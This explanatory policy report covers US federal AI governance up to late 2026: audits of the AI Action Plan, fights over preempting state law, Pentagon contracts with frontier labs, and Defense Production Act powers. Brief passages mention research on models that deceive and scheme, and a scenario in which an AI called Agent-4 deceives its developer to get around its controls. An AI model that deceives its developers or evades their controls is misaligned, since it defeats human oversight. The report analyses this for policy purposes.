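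Others thought the White House had recognized the problem but proposed too little. A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, cited research on models that deceive and scheme, and called the recommendations on interpretability "modest given the potential risks". IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reported that dozens of privacy and AI safety groups had signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan". They signed before the official plan was released, so they were objecting to the administration's general direction rather than to the plan's text.

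The main dispute about voluntary cooperation is whether it gives the government enough information. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argued that it does, because CAISI had agreements with most frontier companies to test models before launch and could warn the government early without a licensing system that would harm the industry. CNAS (2025), a national-security think tank, called the status quo insufficient because a handful of companies hold most of the expertise and the government is trying to catch up. Ball's experience supports CNAS. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, recorded after he left the White House, he said that working there hadn't taught him much more about what goes on inside the labs. He had been a staff adviser on AI, which suggests that the labs were still deciding much of what Washington knew.

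### What agencies had done by August 2026

The Wilson Center, a think tank, checked the plan's recommendations against public records. It counted 103 of them and reported their status as of 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Complete | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

Agencies had therefore finished or partly carried out 59 percent of the recommendations. Two months earlier, Ball had estimated that the plan was 30 to 40 percent done, counting classified work that outsiders can't see. The two figures are compatible because a recommendation counts as partly implemented in the audit even if most of the work remains. The Wilson Center found that agencies had done best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something, and worse on those that needed construction, money from Congress or agreement with companies.

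The items on frontier labs had mixed results. CAISI had become a working evaluator, and the Wilson Center names three of its published assessments, of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These reports are weak evidence of how well CAISI can examine American labs, because publishing results about a foreign competitor is easier than publishing them about an American company whose cooperation is voluntary. The audit found no public evidence of how other agencies use CAISI's results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

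The audit found neither of the two new biosecurity mechanisms. A 2024 screening framework still applied to federally funded life sciences, but it relies on suppliers attesting that they follow the rules, an approach the White House had said it wanted to move beyond. OSTP had not set up a public system for DNA suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers, although some of this work may be secret.

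Agencies had made more progress on access to computing power, which the White House had listed among its measures for open models. A federal program that shares computing resources with academics had supported more than 600 research teams, with contributions from 28 private organizations. But the government had not created the market in computing power that the plan proposed. On security, a presidential memorandum had directed agencies to form partnerships with private companies. The Wilson Center's review doesn't discuss DARPA's interpretability program, the center for sharing threat information or CISA's revised instructions.

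### AGI and loss of control

The plan never mentions AGI, superintelligence, or the possibility that people could lose control of an AI. The closest it comes is the research program on "AI control systems" and a promise in the introduction to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". The introduction describes AI as an industrial revolution and a renaissance. It says AI will complement American workers rather than replace them, although the plan also funds retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI.

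Ball says he had more in mind than he wrote. He expected models with frightening hacking abilities by late 2025 or early 2026, but Washington didn't, so he wrote to suit the views officials held at the time and hoped they would reread the plan once they took AGI more seriously. He now thinks he should have said more openly that the plan was about general-purpose agents that can do all kinds of work.

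This silence is only weak evidence against the scenarios, because neither Aschenbrenner nor *AI 2027* expected Washington to be alarmed by mid-2025. It matters more that nothing in the plan would require a lab to tell any official about an unreleased model like Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. The fictional lab OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government out of self-interest, and the plan relies on real labs having the same motive. By 2026 Ball himself expected the most important decisions to be about models that labs use internally, before any public release.

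The administration and Aschenbrenner both describe a race with China. Aschenbrenner wants to keep the most advanced AI inside a secure government program, while the administration wants American chips and models used all over the world and encourages developers to give some of the models away.

One item does resemble the scenarios. Under the plan, the Pentagon would seek agreements with cloud providers and data-center operators for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Ball said this referred obliquely to the military commandeering all the country's data centers in a crisis. He said it sounded like an idea of Aschenbrenner's, and that he himself had worded it dully enough for people to miss. His description goes further than the text, which covers only agreements and refers to a "significant conflict" rather than a race to build AGI.

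Ball regrets not including advice on what to do when AI became frightening, and how not to panic. That moment came in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos models. According to Ball, the administration restricted foreigners' access to frontier models in June with about 90 minutes' notice, which he found hard to reconcile with a plan to export American AI. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) likewise reported that the White House's approach had "veered" from the document. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI when he said this, thought that career staff and junior appointees were carrying out the plan well, while cabinet-level officials reacted to events without consulting it. He thought those officials were independently arriving at some of its ideas, including a larger role for CAISI and more technical expertise in government.

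## Did Washington stop the states from regulating the labs?

The Action Plan put no binding safety duties on frontier labs, but some states did. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop them with a ten-year moratorium, a clause in a defense bill, an executive order and, in 2026, proposals for a federal law. By early December 2026 none of these had overridden a state's frontier safety law. But the executive order frightened some state legislators into dropping AI bills.

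### How preemption works

Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can displace, or preempt, state laws by forbidding them expressly or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. A state law also gives way if companies can't obey both it and a federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives two examples of preemption by statute. The Airline Deregulation Act bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, and the Clean Air Act restricts state emission rules for new vehicles unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver.

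A federal agency can preempt state law too, but only with rules that Congress has given it the power to make. A president's order to the agencies doesn't preempt state law by itself. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so state AI laws have little federal law to conflict with.

Judges can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, for example by compelling speech or burdening interstate commerce too heavily. The commerce argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, upheld California's rules on pork from other states. The justices refused to treat a law as invalid just because it changes how companies behave outside the state.

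### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority but keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it because she thought it would still endanger state protections for children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

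House Republican leaders tried again late in 2025 through the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year and few members like to vote against. That attempt also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts. Trump then acted without Congress.

### The order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, especially startups, and that some states wanted to force ideological bias into models. The order puts pressure on state laws through several mechanisms.

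| Mechanism | What it can do to a state law | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | Asks a court to strike the law down | A judge has to agree |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | Picks targets for lawsuits and funding cuts | The list has no legal force of its own |
| Broadband condition | Makes the state ineligible for part of its broadband money | The law stays in force, and a court could reject the condition |
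| Conditions on other grants | Offers money if the state agrees not to pass or enforce such laws | The state can refuse the money |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) disclosure standard | Could replace state reporting rules for AI models | The FCC needs authority from a statute |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | Gives companies an argument that federal consumer law overrides the state's | The statement doesn't bind the courts |

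Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in a memo on 9 January 2026, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The Justice Department's first big case was a lawsuit that xAI had filed against Colorado on 9 April. The suit challenged a law that required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or health care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that it would have to retrain or constrain Grok to express the state's view of fairness, and that the law applied to systems built and used far outside Colorado. The Justice Department joined two weeks later with a different claim, that the law violated equal protection by allowing some discrimination meant to increase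 diversity.

On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 law. The lawsuits may have made the legislature act sooner, but the state had already postponed the original law, and the governor had expressed doubts when he signed it.

In August the department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It filed a statement of interest, a brief from a government that isn't a party to the case. Neither case concerns catastrophic risks from frontier models. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), a review of the year's preemption efforts, still treated a court ruling as something to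 watch for.

The funding condition applies to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021. About $21 billion will remain after states have paid for their planned networks. Under the order, Commerce must deny this remainder to states with onerous AI laws, as far as federal law allows. New Hampshire, for example, received $18.6 million for building networks and has nearly $200 million left over, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). But the statute that created the program does not mention AI, and courts have often blocked presidents from adding conditions to money that Congress had already granted.

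Commerce was supposed to name the onerous laws and publish the funding rules by 11 March 2026, but it missed that date. In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised the rules within about two months, and in June the official in charge of the program promised them by the end of the summer. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reports that a notice on 3 September allowed some of the money to go to new networks but left the question of AI laws for later. At the end of September, senators from both parties were still asking for the rest of the rules, and states were still waiting for this money whether or not they had AI laws.

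The threat deterred state legislators more than the rules did. A Missouri senator's bill would have ensured that a person or company was always liable for harm caused by AI, but colleagues warned that it could cost the state $900 million. Louisiana legislators dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House objected. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026), which relays both accounts, also quotes a Commerce official who said the department was targeting only a "handful" of laws. As long as nobody knows which laws those are, cautious legislators have a reason to avoid the whole subject. If the department published a list, most of them would know that their bills are safe, and the listed states would have something to challenge in court.

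The FTC was also late. On 1 July it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's original act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its argument applies to state laws that make companies alter truthful outputs, and California's SB 53 doesn't regulate what models say. The FCC's disclosure standard would threaten SB 53 more directly, but the FCC's deadline for starting work on it doesn't begin to run until Commerce publishes its list.

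### What the states enacted

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after the order. Besides requiring the published safety frameworks and 15-day incident reports described earlier, it protects employees who report catastrophic risks and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also assess catastrophic risk from the models they use internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

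New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, little more than a week after Trump's order. In 2026 the legislature amended it to adopt California's thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large developer. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

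Illinois followed with its own frontier safety law, SB 315. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed that AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He withdrew the bill in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it next session. State legislators had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills of all kinds by July, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). After the November elections, Democrats held 30 governorships and had gained full control of six more state governments, so the White House will have less influence over many of the legislatures it wants to restrain.

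### The labs and the federal bills

OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ten-year moratorium, saying AI was changing too fast for states to give up their powers without a federal standard to replace them. In September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, though it said it preferred a federal law.

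By May 2026, major technology companies were lobbying Congress harder for a national standard that would override state laws, according to policy analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). They were also more willing to accept obligations in exchange. In September, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. The largest labs already had to publish safety frameworks for California, so a similar federal requirement would add little burden, and preemption would protect them from future laws in other states.

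The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which EPIC dismissed as light on protection. Blackburn released a separate draft the same month that would preempt state laws only where they conflicted with it. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI, but not how people use it.

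In return, the largest developers would have faced stricter federal rules than those in SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that licensed independent auditors would check them every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, and that fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would receive $300 million over three years to oversee the system. The draft took its $500 million revenue threshold from SB 53, as well as its definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

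House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer groups also objected. Its sponsors then split it into 11 bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal regulation of the industry proposed so far. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the bills could be recombined for a vote in December.

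The election changed the terms of the proposed deal. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. But it would give the labs much less of what they wanted from a federal law, since any state could still pass stricter rules.

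Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) covers a 1 December panel where both sides argued their case. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. His objection is fair for consumer laws with conflicting definitions but weak against the California and New York frontier laws, which closely resemble each other and put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

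Fiefia replied that states act because Congress doesn't, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government rather than to 50 separate state regimes. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Butler didn't expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia had little confidence in a comprehensive one. The White House Accord of September 2026 can't substitute for a federal law, because voluntary promises by companies don't displace state laws.

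### Why the scenarios leave the states out

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are about weapons, spies and a race with China, areas where the Constitution gives most of the power to the federal government. A governor can't grant security clearances or negotiate with China. The decisive events in *AI 2027* also take place within about a year, and many state legislatures meet for only a few months each year. Preemption comes up in the scenario's notes only as one of the favors OpenBrain hopes to get from the White House.

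The omission hardly matters for the last stage of these forecasts. If Congress created a national AGI project, or the president lawfully used the Defense Production Act to close a lab's program, federal law would override state law.

State law matters more for the earlier months of secrecy. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, and the only officials who know what it can do are federal. SB 53, which California enacted almost six months after the scenario came out, covers internal use. A lab like OpenBrain would have to give the state a summary of any catastrophic risk it had found in using Agent-2 internally. If Agent-4 deceived its developer to get around its controls and this made a catastrophe more likely, the lab would have to report it within 15 days. The theft of Agent-2's weights, however, would count as an incident only if it led to death or injury.

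Even if a company wrote a vague summary or federal officials classified the details, California's emergency office would still have some reason to ask questions months before the leak to the New York Times. To keep the program secret, the White House would need the state's cooperation, a valid national-security ground for withholding the information, or a preemption statute, which Congress has so far declined to pass.

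## What have the labs sold to the government, and on what terms?

Federal agencies were becoming the labs' customers while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating the labs. The Pentagon signed prototype agreements with four labs in mid-2025, gave its staff a chatbot platform that December, and opened its classified networks to eight companies in 2026. Civilian agencies could buy similar products for almost nothing.

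### The Pentagon's four agreements

On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI to develop prototypes of frontier AI for combat and office work. On 14 July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced three more, with Anthropic, Google and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each of the four agreements was worth up to $200 million. The office mainly wanted AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

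A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. It is legally committed only to the money it "obligates". The Department of Defense initially obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1 percent of the ceiling, according to its *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). It obligated the same amount to Google and Anthropic.

Many large Pentagon technology contracts spread a headline sum over many years and guarantee little of it. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) presented OpenAI's agreement as different, partly because the work was due to finish by July 2026. The agreement now looks less different, because HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page of compiled federal award data, shows that by 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had extended it to June 2027 and raised its recorded value by one dollar. The data may leave out classified work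 or payments through other contracts.

All four are "other transaction" agreements, the flexible type of contract that the notes to *AI 2027* suggest for OpenBrain. The two sides can negotiate most of the terms, including who owns the results. *Defence AI*, from Calibre Defence, points out that the agreements are still legally binding. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often order production from the same company without a new competition.

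These agreements also get little outside scrutiny. The Pentagon can put up to $500 million into a single one without notifying Congress, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), which relays a Wired investigation. Companies can pitch products with a video of up to five minutes through a Pentagon marketplace called Tradewinds. An official said some contracts had followed in less than a week. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take part in Tradewinds, but none has confirmed using it for its current agreements. One expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that other transaction agreements cut red tape but are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

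### Briefings, forecasts and engineers

Some of the terms are public because a news outlet sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract documents. All four labs agreed to supply their best models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join its tabletop exercises, and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.

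The labs also have to forecast the risks of their next models, so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". These agreements created a narrow channel for labs to warn the government about a model like Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. The Action Plan of July 2025, which came slightly later, did not require such warnings. The published terms of the agreements call for forecasts and case studies, but not access to unreleased models, and the lab largely decides what to present.

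Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that labs have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She wants independent assessments. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts whether the Pentagon can get enough data about companies' proprietary systems to check them properly.

The Pentagon and the labs later amended the agreements to add more deliverables, which the government blacked out in the released papers. Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI will embed engineers with the military, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The amendment also has a fully redacted section on "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts,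 so it is too early to conclude that OpenAI negotiated more oversight than Google or xAI.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a released version of OpenAI's contract contained a clause requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says it was a draft and that the Pentagon removed the clause after the company objected. In both accounts, the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse its requests.

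OpenAI's description of its limits has also changed. In June 2025 an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's policies ruled out using its models to develop or use weapons. In September 2026 a spokesperson listed narrower limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

### The chatbot platform and the classified networks

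The Pentagon launched an AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as secure but unclassified. It was meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. By 1 May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used the platform, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

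ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the platform on 31 August 2026, more than a year after OpenAI and xAI signed their prototype agreements. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, called the addition "long-anticipated".

On 1 May the Pentagon also announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection to run AI on its classified networks. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is for information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is for highly restricted data. Anthropic was left out because it had refused to drop two limits on military use.

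The Pentagon said the eight companies' products would be available for "lawful operational use" but did not publish the contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked for the full text in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 6 July. Warren (2026) wrote that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the terms. She asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same language, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. She also objected that the Pentagon's only evidence of success was how many employees used AI. A count of users and prompts doesn't show whether the answers were right or the work improved.

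### Claude for a dollar

Civilian agencies buy mostly through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The GSA keeps a "schedule", a catalog of products with prices and terms negotiated in advance. xAI joined the schedule in July 2025, which let every federal office buy its products (Fortune, 2025). Agencies that order from the schedule get the listed product on the listed terms, without the custom prototypes or risk forecasts that the Pentagon negotiated.

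In August 2025 the labs began to offer their products through GSA for almost nothing. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, and GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would provide Claude to all three branches of government for $1. The labs were taking a loss to win users who might stay when the offers ended.

Anthropic has since moved to ordinary billing. Under a deal announced on 27 October 2026, agencies pay for what they use, at a 40 percent discount and with no minimum, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. State and local governments can buy on the same terms. Anthropic says that about 500 government organizations use Claude and that the deal could save the government $1 billion. If the whole saving comes from the discount, governments would pay Anthropic $1.5 billion, nearly twice the combined ceilings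 of the four Pentagon agreements. But the $1.5 billion rests on Anthropic's own estimate of the saving, and no agency has committed to buying that much.

### The neutrality order

The federal government also set terms for the models' output. In July 2025, on the day of the Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on "woke" AI. It tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

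The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies' spending, turned the principles into purchasing rules in a memo of 11 December 2025. Agencies have to write them into new contracts for language models and, where feasible, into existing ones. Vendors have to supply documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how they trained and evaluated the model, and give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more detail but should avoid demanding model weights. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the order lets an agency cancel the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

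A lab can meet most of these requirements with paperwork it already produces. But "neutral" has no agreed test, so an agency that wants to drop a supplier could look for a slanted answer and use it as grounds. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, which limits its effect on the Pentagon's classified work. It also doesn't restrict what a lab sells to anyone else, although maintaining a separate version of a model for the government would cost money.

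### What $200 million buys

In June 2025 OpenAI claimed annual recurring revenue of $10 billion. Breaking Defense calculated that the $200 million ceiling was 2 percent of that. Spread over the two years of the extended agreement, the ceiling is 1 percent a year. The $2 million the Pentagon had obligated was less than two hours' revenue.

As the labs grew, the $200 million contract ceiling became a smaller share of their revenue. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of more than $5 billion in August 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's terms, so the share fell from almost 4 percent to 1.4 percent. Later in 2026, $200 million would have paid for about two days of the computing power that Anthropic reportedly rents from SpaceX. A company can afford to lose that much over a principle, so threatening to cancel the contract gives the Pentagon little power over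 it.

The direct agreements understate what the labs earn from the government, because officials also use the labs' models through cloud companies and other contractors' software. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched contract descriptions from September 2023 to March 2026 for mentions of AI. They found $7.2 billion in obligations and a potential value of $91.8 billion, almost 99 percent of it at the Pentagon. Established contractors dominate this market. SpaceX also launches rockets for the Pentagon and NASA, and officials could use that business to put pressure on its AI division.

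The government has more leverage through access, reputation and security clearances. A lab can't work on a classified network unless the government approves its systems and clears its staff. Without that work, the lab sees less of how the military uses AI and has fewer chances to shape military plans. Sacra's *xAI Gains Pentagon Inclusion Signal*, a note from an investment research firm, argues that the 2025 award mattered less to xAI as revenue than as proof that the Pentagon considered it a frontier supplier, which could reassure business customers. A public break with the government could worry a lab's business customers, especially if other contractors stopped using the lab's products.

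The Pentagon also comes to depend on its suppliers. In September 2026, about seven months after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, officials were still moving classified work off the company's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). They had put the move on a fast track and expected to finish by October.

### Compared with OpenBrain's contract

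In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department starts to buy more from OpenBrain in late 2026, and officials later gain control of the lab by amending the contract. The real purchases came earlier. The department signed its first agreement with OpenAI two months after the scenario was published and had reached deals for classified networks by May 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland correctly guessed the type of contract, though they were unsure about it. They were also right that the department would be slow to put the technology to use, as the wait for ChatGPT and Grok shows. The high priority rating they suggested doesn't appear in the public notice of OpenAI's agreement.

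In *AI 2027*, the White House uses contract amendments to tell OpenBrain how to guard its models and whom it may employ. In the negotiations that became public in 2026, the Pentagon instead mostly wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use the models. The terms published so far give officials no say over what a lab trains or when it releases a model, though the redacted sections could contain security requirements.

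The biggest difference is the number of suppliers. OpenBrain is so far ahead that officials have only one company to deal with, whereas the Pentagon began with four labs and says it wants to avoid depending on any single vendor. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can replace a lab that refuses its terms. But having several suppliers also makes contracts a poor way to control how frontier AI develops, because officials would need the same clauses in every leading lab's agreement, and a lab that refused could keep training models for its commercial customers.

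## Could the Defense Production Act be used to command a lab?

A lab can turn down an ordinary government contract, but under the Defense Production Act (DPA) a president can make a company accept one. Congress passed the law in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to get materials and factory capacity to the military. A president could probably use it today to put the government ahead of a lab's other customers. It is much less clear whether the act covers removing a model's safeguards or moving one company's computing power to another, and no court has ruled on either.

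The original act had seven parts, called titles, and one of them let the government requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with powers over wages, prices, labor disputes and credit. Only Titles I, III and VII remain, and none of them lets a president confiscate a lab's data centers or model weights.

| Power | What a president could seek from a lab | Main limit or doubt |
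|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Its existing service, ahead of other customers | Little doubt if the lab already sells the service on those terms |
| Compelled contracts (Title I) | Work it has refused to do | May not cover products it doesn't sell |
| Allocation (Title I) | Control over who uses its chips and data centers | Presidents have rarely used it since the Korean War |
| Financing (Title III) | Expansion in return for loans, purchases or subsidies | The lab can refuse the money |
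| Information gathering (Title VII) | Reports on training, security and test results | May not cover safety reports on commercial products |
| Voluntary agreements (Title VII) | Cooperation with rivals, with some protection from antitrust law | The lab can refuse to join |

### Priority orders and allocation

Under Title I, the government can attach a priority rating to a contract, and the company must then fill that order before its unrated ones. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that, for a lab, this would put government requests at the front of the queue for the same model everyone else uses. Agencies regularly use ratings to buy software and IT services, and he considers this power well established.

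A company with a rated order also has to pass the rating on to its suppliers. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI a rated contract, OpenAI could require a cloud company to serve that contract before its other customers. A lab that rents its computing power could therefore lose some of it without receiving an order itself. Anthropic rents from SpaceX, for example, and a rated order to SpaceX could take priority over Anthropic's contract. Anthropic might not be able to claim damages, because the DPA protects companies from liability for complying with it. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied that protection to McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because military orders for the Vietnam War came first.

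Title I also lets the president make companies accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the pandemic. Otherwise presidents have hardly used allocation since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the highest military appeals court.

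The Commerce Department's regulations describe three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside reserves capacity for future priority orders, a directive requires a company to do or stop doing something, and an allotment limits how much of a resource can go to a particular use. On a literal reading, Commerce could make a cloud company reserve half its AI chips for defense work, or cap the computing power that anyone may use for a private training run. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that this might amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project, without literal nationalization. She adds that people dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

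Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, though the statute's wording ties them to control of the general market. AI chips could plausibly pass the test. A trained model is a harder case because the developer can copy it at almost no cost, and only the chips that run it are scarce.

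### Money, information and cooperation

Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments, and subsidies to help companies expand production needed for national defense. Officials could use these tools to finance chip factories or power equipment, and could attach conditions, but they can't use them to force a lab to take part. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortfall normally need an act of Congress, although the president can waive this requirement in a national emergency.

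Under Title VII, the president can demand reports and records, with subpoenas if necessary. This is the most direct way to get the test results a lab already has. The same title lets competitors coordinate for defense purposes and gives them a defense against antitrust lawsuits, but the attorney general first has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Labs could use such an agreement to share warnings about dangerous models or pool some computing power, but no company has to join.

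### The reporting order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which relied on Title VII, is the only publicly known use of the DPA to impose duties on frontier labs. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. California later adopted the same threshold in SB 53.

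The order gave officials information but no power to stop a training run. It also mostly let the labs choose which tests to run. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it never required specific evaluations or reports of particular capabilities. A lab that hadn't tested whether its model could copy itself would have had no result to report.

Republicans called the order overreach. The strongest legal objection was that the DPA's information power is for administering the act, which is about industrial capacity rather than the safety of commercial software. The administration could reply that it couldn't plan to use AI for defense, or to defend against it, without knowing what the models could do. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. When President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the rule wasn't final and no court had ruled on the objection.

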